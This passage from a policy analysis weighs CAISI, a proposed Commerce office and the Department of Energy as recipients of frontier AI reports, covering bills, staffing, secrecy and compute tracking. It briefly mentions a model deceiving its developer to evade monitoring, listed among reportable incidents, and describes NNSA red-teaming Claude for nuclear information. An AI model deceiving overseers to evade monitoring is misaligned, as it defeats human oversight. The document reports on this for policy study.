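Defenders of the center can reply that people who can test a frontier model are the regime's scarcest resource, and that Congress can add enforcement to the center or assign it to another agency. The pay figures support the claim about scarcity. Only five posts in the 33-person estimate were for lawyers and investigators, and the government already employs thousands of both. The claim about enforcement is harder to defend. Several years of BIS cases against large companies suggest that an enforcement culture comes from experience, and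 Congress cannot create one at a testing center through legislation.

Giving enforcement to another agency is more promising, but it does not fully protect CAISI's relationship with developers. If CAISI shares its findings with an agency that issues fines, developers will treat CAISI's testers as that agency's investigators. If CAISI keeps its findings to itself, the enforcing agency may penalize late paperwork but miss a false safety claim. A workable rule might let the enforcing agency see a finding only when it contradicts something the company has formally filed. Developers with honest filings could then discuss problems openly with testers.

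The center could put some pressure on companies without new power to punish them. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI systems. A developer that failed an evaluation might lose federal sales. That would matter little to a company that earns most of its income from private customers, and it would not affect models that a company uses only in-house.

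### H.R. 9363

A Commerce Secretary created CAISI, and another secretary could close it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has called for making it a permanent part of NIST. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The text below comes from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22.

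Much of the bill would write existing practice into law. The center could sign voluntary agreements with developers outside hostile countries and run classified or unclassified evaluations with them. Its director would have 180 days to help publish a definition of the covered systems. The director could also send assessments to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, without first going through the Secretary of Commerce.

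The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the center's current funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, which would cover the present center and a reporting office but not an expansion of testing. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries up to the vice president's. This would help fill a few senior posts, though the salaries would still be far below industry pay.

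Two clauses in the bill would stop the center from running a reporting regime. One gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The other bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using what a developer gives the center to regulate the developer's related activities. If a company filed a statement that its model could not plan a cyberattack and the center's tests showed that it could, the company would argue that no agency could use the results against it because they came from a model it had lent the center. Unless a later reporting law amended the second clause, the center's best evidence would be useless for enforcement.

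The legal protection would also be limited. The center would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. That may be reasonable for a testing program, but an archive of trade secrets needs a permanent owner. The director would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The bill also allows but does not require a study of moving the center elsewhere in Commerce or making it a separate agency, so its sponsors do not seem certain that NIST is the right place. Like the other pending bills, the bill lapses in January unless Congress acts first.

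Obernolte's proposals have shifted responsibility away from CAISI. An earlier House draft gave CAISI's director most of the duties that the later FRONTIER Act assigns to a new Commerce under secretary. Senator Cantwell's framework would have NIST continue to write standards.

### Three heads since April

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns to direct the center and removed him within days. MeriTalk, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the outset. Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher who joined in 2024 as the institute's head of AI safety, left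 at about the same time.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the center's acting director since Fall left. His NIST job already covers several laboratories and a national standards program. Commerce officials said in July that they expected to name a successor to Fall in the coming weeks, but they had not done so by November 8.

Burns's removal is the most worrying of these changes. A director who held shares in a developer would have a conflict of interest. But few people can test frontier models without having worked at a company that builds them, so excluding one company's former employees shrinks an already small pool of candidates. The removal also suggests that a developer's standing with the White House could affect who reads its reports. Two months later, Lutnick sent the letter that led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models.

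Control has since shifted toward the White House. On October 12 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials there. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes that report and adds that, about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two presidential aides, science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help run the center. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

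Some people see an advantage in this because a small center close to the president might get more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. The arrangement also depends on individuals. Cairncross lost his job on November 19 after clashing with colleagues and technology companies over AI oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It is unclear whether his successor, Kirsten Davies, will take over his role at the center. Raman holds the title, but Kratsios may now have more influence over the center's work.

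### Verdict on the center

CAISI is much better than BIS at judging what a model can do, and its DeepSeek evaluation is good evidence of this. That lead depends on a small staff and budget, and the center has already lost at least one of its best-known experts. Congress should watch whether CAISI ever finds something in its assessments of American models that the developers missed. If it only confirms companies' own claims for two years, it has probably lost its best people or its access.

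It is uncertain whether the center can handle secrets. Staff work with the NSA and other agencies on classified evaluations, so some presumably hold clearances, but the center handles the unclassified part. A $10 million budget is unlikely to cover the protection an archive of training methods would need. Warning signs would include analysts traveling to another agency to read filings, or White House aides opening them without a logged reason.

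The center has no enforcement record to judge. It has never had the power to fine a company, and the bill to make it permanent would not give it that power. If Congress put it in charge of reporting anyway, staff would probably respond to missed deadlines with reminders rather than penalties, because the center's testers would need the same companies' help with the next model.

Political exposure is as serious a problem at CAISI as at BIS. The main worry at BIS is a secretary who reverses decisions, whereas the White House can change CAISI's director, reporting line and perhaps its findings without announcing any decision. Congress could require a Senate-confirmed director with a fixed term, and prompt notice to the oversight committees whenever a director leaves or an official outside the center changes an assessment. If the director's post is still vacant in the summer of 2027, a year after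 Fall resigned, lawmakers should hesitate to give the center any role beyond reading test results.

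## A new office inside the Commerce Department

BIS knows how to police companies and CAISI knows how to test models, but reporting would be a secondary task for both. Congress could instead create an office in the Commerce Department that handles only the reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, moved toward that idea during 2026. Their June draft relied on CAISI, their July bill created a new under secretary, and in November Trahan, on her own, proposed an Office of AI Security. The companies' duties changed much less across these proposals than the plans for setting up the office, such as who picks its head and who pays its staff.

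### Three versions in less than six months

Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 4 as a draft for comment. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, pay for outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). State and federal regulators would have received the incident reports, and the Commerce Secretary could have set minimum standards by rule, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

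The secretary would also have appointed CAISI's director, who would have done most of the government's share of the work. The draft would have established the center in law and authorized $100 million a year for it for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, about ten times what CAISI gets now. It would also have let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the law would "allocate" $300 million, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

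Seven weeks later the two introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill never mentions CAISI. It gives the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position created only by an entry in the list of definitions, which gives the title and adds "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The rest of the bill does not establish the office, authorize money for it or let it hire outside the usual rules.

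The under secretary would still receive many reports. Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years would also register and commission an audit every year, and send a quarterly summary of the risks of using their own models in-house. Those with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue would hire a private verification organization, which would report to the under secretary at least every six months.

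The under secretary would write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, license the verification organizations, and define which changes to a model require a new public report. The under secretary could order extra assessments but could not impose fines. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to the system, would have to sue for them. Only the secretary could suspend a model, after consulting the under secretary but without needing their agreement.

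Like most of the other bills, the FRONTIER Act would not require advance notice of training runs or a register of clusters. The under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold by rule but could not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. They add that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

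| | June draft | July bill | November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | CAISI director | Under Secretary for AI Security | Assistant secretary, heading an Office of AI Security |
| Who appoints the head | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | President, with Senate confirmation |
| What comes in | Critical incidents; audits | Incidents; registrations; quarterly risk summaries; audits; verifiers' reports | Wider incident reports; disclosures about AI that helps build AI |
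| What the office decides | Which private auditors qualify | Framework rules; verifiers' licenses; which model changes count; higher thresholds | Awaiting bill text |
| Money | $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029; fees | None authorized; fees for the register only | Awaiting bill text |
| Hiring | Pay above the normal federal scale | Ordinary civil service rules | Awaiting bill text |

### Why it matters who appoints the head

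Under the Constitution, the president nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them, but Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers without the Senate. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that officers are generally inferior if someone the Senate has confirmed directs and supervises their work. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court found that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary had too much power for inferior officers, because no confirmed official could review their decisions. The Court therefore let the director of the patent office review them.

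The July bill is open to a similar challenge. It gives the under secretary the power to write rules and license verifiers, and no clause lets the secretary reverse those decisions. A verifier that lost its license could argue that only a confirmed officer may take it away, and a developer facing a penalty could argue that only a confirmed officer may write the rule it broke. The government would have a decent answer, since the secretary could dismiss the under secretary at any time. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court relied on that kind of power when it upheld the appointment of a panel of health experts, but it also relied on the health secretary's power to block the panel's recommendations.

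Congress could let the Commerce Secretary review all of the office's decisions. That would make the appointment of the office's head easier to defend in court, but it would also let a secretary more easily overrule the office as a favor to one company. Senate confirmation of the head would avoid this trade-off, because a confirmed officer may make final decisions.

Confirmation also affects who gets the job. Every other under secretary of commerce must be confirmed, and senators can use the hearing to ask about a nominee's shares, former employers and plans. Someone appointed by the secretary could start within weeks and leave just as quickly. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026) reports that when Commerce dropped Collin Burns as CAISI director, his last employer, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use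 of its technology. If the post had required confirmation, the Senate could not have stopped the department from dropping him, but it would have had a reason to ask why.

The protection applies mainly at appointment, because the president could still dismiss a confirmed assistant secretary. An assistant secretary also ranks below an under secretary. But Trahan's version would give the Senate's incoming Democratic majority a say over whom Trump puts in charge, which may be part of its appeal to her. Confirmation would take several months. The Vacancies Act lets presidents fill Senate-confirmed posts with acting officials when the holder has died, resigned or become unable to serve, so it may not cover a post that nobody has ever held. The bill should name the person who runs the office until the Senate votes.

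### An office without a founding section

Soon after the July bill appeared, one critic argued that it would create an office unable to do the work the bill assigns. The critic expected little of CAISI after its recent departures, but doubted that a new office with less money and no hiring powers would do better. Comparison with other bills supports the complaint. The FRONTIER Act sets no date for appointing anyone, while the House Science Committee's substitute text of H.R. 9363 would give Commerce three months to appoint CAISI's director. Senator Romney's 2024 bill would have borrowed staff from eight other bodies.

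Congress can appropriate money for an office without a separate authorization, so the missing figure would not prevent the office from being funded. Timing is a bigger problem. The next regular budget year starts on October 1, 2027. If the president signed the bill before April 4 of that year, the 180-day deadlines would pass before the budget year began, and the office would have to write its rules with money and people from elsewhere in Commerce. BIS and NIST would be the obvious sources, but neither has many specialists to spare.

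Fees could help, but the July bill limits them to the cost of running the register, a job for one or two people. If ten large developers instead split the cost of the 33-person reporting office estimated earlier, about $10 million a year, each would pay $1 million. That is roughly 0.3 percent of the minimum average annual AI spending that qualifies a developer as large. Fees on that scale would free the office from the yearly budget fight but make it depend on the companies it monitors.

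Supporters have not answered the criticism directly. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, collects praise from nine organizations and several individual experts, none of whom discussed how the new office would get started. Bullock called the measure "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it still had flaws. Trahan said in a later statement from her office that the sponsors had taken their critics' objections seriously, but she was talking about the June draft. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models during tests. That language would have added to the new office's duties.

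One supporter, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, argued that a competitive market of private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. His argument suggests that the office can be small if the verifiers do the technical work. The scheduled paperwork would also be light. If there were ten large developers, five of them in the top tier, they would submit about 80 filings a year, not counting incident reports.

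The bill would let the under secretary license a verifier only after finding that "every element" of its plan is adequate, so someone in the office has to know what a good test of a dangerous model looks like before the first verifier starts work. The under secretary could convene expert panels, but the people best qualified for them will often work for developers or would-be verifiers.

### The first 180 days

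Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to open two confidential reporting channels and finish three sets of regulations, covering safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and the criteria for changes to models and frameworks. The bill requires the normal federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers them in the final rule. The White House budget office also reviews important rules before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is, and each review may take up to 90 days.

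The table estimates how many days these steps would take. Both columns are assumptions, the first for when everyone hurries and the second for a more usual pace.

| Step | Hurried | Usual |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary chooses and vets the under secretary | 30 | 60 |
| Borrowed staff draft the proposals | 45 | 90 |
| White House reviews the proposals | 30 | 60 |
| Public comments | 30 | 60 |
| Staff answer comments and write the final rules | 30 | 90 |
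| White House reviews the final rules | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 195 | 420 |

Even the hurried schedule misses the date by two weeks, and the usual one by eight months. BIS had experienced staff and needed only one rule, yet it took more than ten months after Biden's order to publish a proposal. Waiting for Senate confirmation would add months to either schedule unless an interim head could start the drafting.

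An agency may skip the comment stage if it has good cause, but courts often don't accept a tight deadline as good cause. Congress could remove the doubt by allowing temporary rules that take effect at once, with comments afterwards. It could also stagger the deadlines so that the rules companies need soonest come first.

Large developers must publish their safety frameworks a year after enactment whether or not the minimum requirements are ready, so on the usual schedule they would publish first and rewrite later. A late licensing rule would do more harm, because the top tier's duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the first license. If the rule arrived on time and the first license took another 90 days, verification would become compulsory 21 months after enactment, compared with 29 months on the usual schedule. A secretary who disliked the scheme could postpone it indefinitely by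 never filling the post, since the bill contains no fallback date.

The reporting channels have the best chance of being ready because they need a secure form and storage, not a full rule. BIS already runs a portal for chemical declarations that the office could copy. Federal paperwork law would still require about 90 days of public notices before the office could use the form. If an under secretary arrived on day 30 and approved a form by day 60, the channels could open around day 150. Until then, developers would have nowhere to file their 72-hour incident reports, which must go through these channels.

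The July bill's limits on state laws make that gap more serious. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers, and it does not delay the start of the ban. "New" could mean only duties that states add afterwards, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists laws from California, New York and Illinois as targets. If a court agreed with the sponsors, companies could stop reporting incidents to states months before they had to report them to Commerce. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Trahan's November revision would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, which would close much of the gap.

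### The office against the four criteria

A new office would start with no technical capacity and would compete with CAISI for the same few experts. It would do best if Congress told CAISI to test models for the office and gave the office the June draft's pay authority. If the office approved its first verifiers without rejecting or rewriting any of their test plans, it would probably lack the expertise to judge them.

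The office would also have to borrow approved rooms and a classified network. The July bill limits access to incident reports to staff who need to know their contents, but lets any state attorney general opt in to receive them. A report on a flaw in a model's safeguards could end up in dozens of state offices with uneven security and different public records laws. The bill's exemption from federal records requests covers the verifiers' reports but not the incident reports, so developers would have to rely on general exemptions for those. The bill also conflicts with itself on the yearly audits, because one clause gives the under secretary a redacted copy while another requires developers to send the full version of anything they publish with redactions.

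A new office would start with no enforcement habits, good or bad. It could recruit BIS investigators and make inspections routine from the first year, and unlike CAISI, it would not need to stay on friendly terms with developers. The July bill's penalties, up to $1 million a day for most violations, are large enough to matter, but only the Attorney General or a state could sue. The office's enforcement record would therefore depend on how many cases it referred to them and how many they took up.

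Political exposure is the weakest point of the July text, although the bill limits the secretary in one respect. Its emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after 45 days, and a longer one would need written findings that the secretary must publish, with redactions. Under the bill, Lutnick would have had to meet those conditions in June if he had acted on that ground, but a secretary could still claim a different ground. Courts could not normally review the first order until a final one replaced it. The secretary would also choose the under secretary, could dismiss them, and could ignore their advice. Senate confirmation provides a check on the choice. The bill already requires the secretary to send each order to the oversight committees within three days,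 and Congress could address the risk of ignored advice by requiring the secretary to include the office's written opinion.

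## The Department of Energy

Because it builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, the Department of Energy already has testers, secure rooms and computers, which a new office in Commerce would have to borrow. It also runs two reporting systems, one for energy companies and one for holders of nuclear material. But it has little experience enforcing rules on other kinds of companies, and its laboratories work closely with the AI developers that would have to report.

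### Laboratories and computers

The department already owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The contractor-run laboratories are the kind of organization that the Federation of American Scientists wants Commerce to set up for CAISI. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories, also study biological and cyber threats.

The three fastest supercomputers in the November 2025 Top500 ranking were all at Department of Energy laboratories: El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. The ranking omits most clusters owned by AI companies, because the companies do not enter them. El Capitan has about 45,000 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations a second at the low precision used in AI training. Their combined speed is less than half the threshold BIS proposed for reporting a cluster. At a third of full speed, El Capitan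 would need about 80 days for a training run of 10^26 operations.

The department therefore could not retrain a frontier model to check a developer's account of how it was made. Testing a finished model takes far less computing, and El Capitan already runs classified work. But El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so AI testers would have to compete with weapons scientists for time on it. A bill that chose the department should reserve a share of that time for AI testing.

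### Clearances and a classified test

Most of the government classifies information under rules the president issues. The Department of Energy also has its own system under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes nuclear weapon design information secret from the moment someone works it out, even at a private company. The department grants its own clearances, and the higher one, called Q, is roughly equal to Top Secret. Thousands of laboratory scientists hold a Q clearance and work in rooms approved for classified information. An AI developer's training methods are not nuclear secrets, so officials would have to classify them under the president's rules, but the department could handle them in the same rooms with many of the same people.

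The department has had security failures too. In 2000, after a scandal over lost secrets at Los Alamos, Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-independent part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons. In July 2025, hackers got into NNSA systems through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. The department said that the hackers had reached very few systems and that it knew of no loss of classified information.

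#### A year of testing Claude

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began trying to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The work had to take place there because an Anthropic employee without a clearance could not judge whether an answer about bomb design was right, and the people who could were not free to explain their reasoning.

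Anthropic has not published what the testers got the model to reveal, but it has said that after a year of testing, NNSA gave it a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. Because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, the two sides checked the classifier on invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

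The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. If there were 300 prompts, those rates imply that about 80 were harmless and 220 were harmful, of which the classifier missed 11. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless prompts would still have a fair chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second program then recognized as harmless. It also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

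All these figures come from the company and measure the filter rather than the model. The exercise is still good evidence that Energy can test a frontier model under secrecy and turn the results into something a developer can use. CAISI cannot do this alone for nuclear weapons, since it is responsible for unclassified evaluations. But the developer volunteered, and nuclear weapons are the subject NNSA knows best. Congress could learn less from NNSA's record about how the agency would handle a model that was good at hacking.

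### The Energy Information Administration

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's statistics agency, requires power plants, utilities, refineries and other energy companies to fill in its forms. It runs ten surveys on electricity alone, some annual, some monthly and one daily (EIA 2025), so quarterly reports from AI companies would fit its existing practice. Its authority to require the forms comes mainly from the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. A letter to the agency, published by Senator Warren's office, points out that the act also covers facilities engaged in "major energy consumption", which would include a large data center. A company that refuses to answer risks a civil fine of somewhat more than $10,000 a day, about a hundredth of the daily maximum in several AI bills.

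The law that created the department in 1977 lets the EIA's administrator collect and publish data without any other official's approval. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) rates this legal autonomy as the strongest among the 13 main federal statistical agencies. No official at BIS or CAISI has comparable autonomy. However, the president can dismiss the administrator at any time.

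#### Counting data centers

The government does not yet know how much electricity data centers use, because utilities report sales by broad customer type, such as residential or industrial, and do not list data centers separately. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* describes a Harvard-led study that had to work from building footprints. The researchers found 403 very large data centers and estimated their use at 82 terawatt-hours a year, about 2 percent of American electricity. Their estimate for Virginia was about 15 percent of the state's electricity sales, while the state's largest utility put data centers at 28 percent of its own sales.

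The EIA first attempted a similar count in 2024, when it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose machines are another kind of data center. It stopped after two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, Kearney reported for Reuters. The agency has moved more slowly since. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, in Washington state and around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies with data centers (EIA 2026). The questions covered electricity use, cooling and "server metrics". Administrator Tristan Abbey told Senator Warren in an April letter that he planned further pilots in at least three more states and then a compulsory national survey (EIA 2026).

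The national survey followed on November 27, when the EIA proposed Form EIA-872. It would go once a year to every data center designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours on it in total, or just under nine hours each. Comments are due by January 26, 2027. The EIA did not say in its notice whether companies would have to answer, although Abbey had told Warren that they would.

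Texas's efforts to collect information from data centers suggest how much mandatory reporting and confidentiality matter. Martinez (2026) reported in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* that fewer than a third of companies answered a state agency's survey. When Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of more than 400 projects, with over 250 questions, 95 percent of the projects answered. The grid operator then asked for permission to publish the individual answers, but by December 3 only six projects had indicated they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The grid operator thought companies were worried about revealing their exact locations and offered to publish only the county. Owners of large AI clusters would have the same worry, with more reason.

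Form EIA-872 would be a good start on a list of possible clusters, but the EIA plans to collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality law that would prevent a reporting agency from using them for anything but statistics. Officials could publish the total megawatts of data centers in Virginia, but they could not look up which owner had failed to register a cluster. The data would also be old, because the 2027 survey would cover 2026. A cluster that opened in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 survey.

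Congress could avoid the first problem by writing a separate rule for clusters. The EIA already collects details of individual power plants on another form and publishes most of them by name. A cluster register could work the same way, except that the EIA would send the entries to the reporting agency instead of publishing them. This would somewhat strain companies' trust in the EIA, since data center owners who had answered a statistical survey might worry that the next form would be used against them.

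Electricity companies will soon supply some of the same information. On December 1 Congress gave final approval to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes as mainly a law to speed up power and infrastructure projects. The act would require utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Federal energy regulators have also approved a register of customers that use 50 megawatts or more in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. A cluster of 100,000 current chips draws more than 100 megawatts. These records would help officials locate large clusters, but a meter reading cannot show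 whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

### Tracking nuclear material, and tracking compute

People who want the government to track AI chips often compare them to uranium and plutonium. The comparison can be tested because NNSA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate agency that licenses civilian reactors, already run a national ledger of nuclear materials, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System.

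The ledger records who holds what and when it moves. A company that ships as little as one gram of plutonium or of the uranium used in weapons must report the shipment by the end of the next working day, and the recipient must file its own report within ten days, so officials can match the two. Holders also report their stocks regularly. Those reports are checked by taking the opening stock, adding what arrived or was produced, subtracting what left or was used up, and comparing the result with a physical count. Measurement errors always produce a small difference, but a large one triggers an investigation.

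The same arithmetic works for AI chips. Suppose an owner starts the year with 100,000 chips, buys 20,000, sells 5,000 and scraps 1,000. An inspector should find 114,000. If there are only 113,200, the owner has to explain the missing 800. Just as only a few plants enrich uranium, a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so officials could start tracking chips when they leave the factory. Reports from both seller and buyer would have exposed a gap in a case like Megaspeed's much sooner than an inspection could have.

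This accounting does not work for compute itself, because used compute leaves nothing physical to measure. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at a third of full speed can do about 10^27 operations in a year. If its owner reports three training runs of 10^26 operations each, 70 percent of the year's work is unaccounted for, which is enough for seven more runs of that size. Most of it probably went to answering customers and running small experiments, but an inspector would have to trust the owner's logs or the cloud company's bills to confirm that.

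| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Operations in a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an inspector checks | Weighs and analyzes it | Counts them | Reads logs and bills |
| Who may hold or use it | Licensed holders | Almost anyone in the United States | Anyone with access to chips |
| What happens to a stolen copy | The owner's stock shrinks | The owner's stock shrinks | The thief has the model and the owner still has it too |
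| How the danger changes | Physics sets the amount needed for a bomb | New chips do more work | Better methods need fewer operations |

Licensing is the most important difference in the table. Possessing enough plutonium without a license is already an offense, so officials do not need the ledger to show that a secret owner did anything else. Owning a hundred thousand AI chips in Ohio requires no license. An unregistered cluster would be illegal only if a reporting law made it so, and officials could not use radiation detectors to find it.

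The Department of Energy would bring experience from tracking nuclear material to a chip ledger, and its two-sided transfer report, filed by both sender and receiver, is worth copying whichever agency runs the ledger. But even in nuclear material tracking, the department does not discipline private companies. Its National Nuclear Security Administration helps keep the records, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission penalizes licensees for errors in them.

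### A department with few companies to police

Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave the licensing of civilian nuclear companies to a separate regulator, so the Department of Energy has done little of that work. The department can fine its own contractors for unsafe nuclear work and manufacturers whose appliances use too much electricity. It also decides who may export natural gas and who may share nuclear technology with foreigners. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has imposed penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars on energy traders, is formally part of the department, but its commissioners do not take orders from the secretary. The department's regulatory record includes no software companies, and no company as rich as Google that did not want to deal with it.

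The contractor system makes this harder. Only federal officials could decide to act on the testers' findings, as with the laboratory proposed for CAISI, so the department would need federal staff who could judge both the laboratories' work and the developer's filing.

The laboratories also do business with the companies they would check, and a laboratory director whose researchers depend on a developer's model has a reason to keep that developer happy. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. That October the department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips for Argonne. In December it signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, for the Genesis Mission, its program to speed up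 science with AI.

The tests still have value despite these arrangements. Scientists who use a model every day learn its weaknesses, and the laboratories have long kept weapons secrets from visiting industrial partners. The risk to trade secrets seems greater to me than the risk of dishonest results, because a scientist could read one developer's training methods and work with its rival on the same day. A reporting law could bar anyone who reads filings from working on joint projects with a developer for a year or two. The secretary also has a conflict of interest, because the department promotes AI.

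### Staff and money since 2025

The Department of Energy has lost many of the people who would run a reporting office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* reports that more than 2,700 federal employees have left the department under the current administration, 65 percent of them through a government-wide resignation offer that took little account of their expertise. The number of management and program analysts, who do much of the follow-up on paperwork, fell by 40 percent. The department hired 193 people between January and May 2026, more than in nearly all of 2025, but departures still exceeded hires. More than a third of new hires since February 2025 were political staff.

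Those figures leave out NNSA, which has had its own staffing problems. The department fired several hundred NNSA employees in February 2025 and took most of them back within days. During the government shutdown that October, it furloughed about 1,400 more, most of the agency's federal workforce. NNSA's budget of more than $20 billion a year could easily cover a reporting office, so money is not the main problem.

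The EIA is in worse condition. It lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key US Energy Data Delayed or Suspended as DOGE Staff Cuts Bite* (2025), and it delayed a report on uranium and suspended one on solar equipment. The American Statistical Association estimates that the agency's staff has fallen 35 percent since fiscal 2024. Its budget has stayed at $135 million, and the administration requested 246 positions for fiscal 2026, about as many as remain. Adding 33 people for AI reporting would increase the staff by an eighth. Without them, the agency would probably give AI filings lower priority than the weekly oil figures that traders wait for.

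The cuts also show the limits of the EIA's legal protection. The administrator may publish without anyone's approval, but that is of limited use without enough staff to write the reports. *How EIA staffing purge could promote Trump’s view of fossil fuels* (Waldman and Dabbs, 2025) reported that conservatives wanted the agency's analysis to play down clean energy. According to EHN's *Trump administration quietly curbs key U.S. energy reports amid staff cuts*, a summary of ProPublica's reporting, the agency later published its main annual forecast without most of the usual analysis and canceled its 2025 international forecast. Staff shortages account for the cancellation, and perhaps for some of the missing analysis.

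### What Energy could be trusted with

The Department of Energy is the strongest candidate so far on technical capacity, if Congress counts the laboratories as well as the federal staff. It has computers, weapons experts and a tested way of working with a developer under secrecy. It is weaker on everyday AI development, such as how a company trains a model and what a normal training plan looks like. One sign of failure would be laboratories returning careful nuclear assessments while reports on hacking and loss of control waited for months. Another would be developers' engineers running the tests while laboratory staff watched.

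The Department of Energy is well ahead of Commerce in handling secrets. It is also the hardest agency to leave out, because few people outside Energy and the Defense Department may lawfully see the information that a model capable of designing a nuclear weapon would produce. Someone with a Q clearance has to read the reports on such models, whichever agency receives the others. The danger is that Energy officials would classify routine filings too, until companies and other agencies could no longer discuss them. Congress could ask each year how many filings the department had classified and how many people outside the department had been able to read them.

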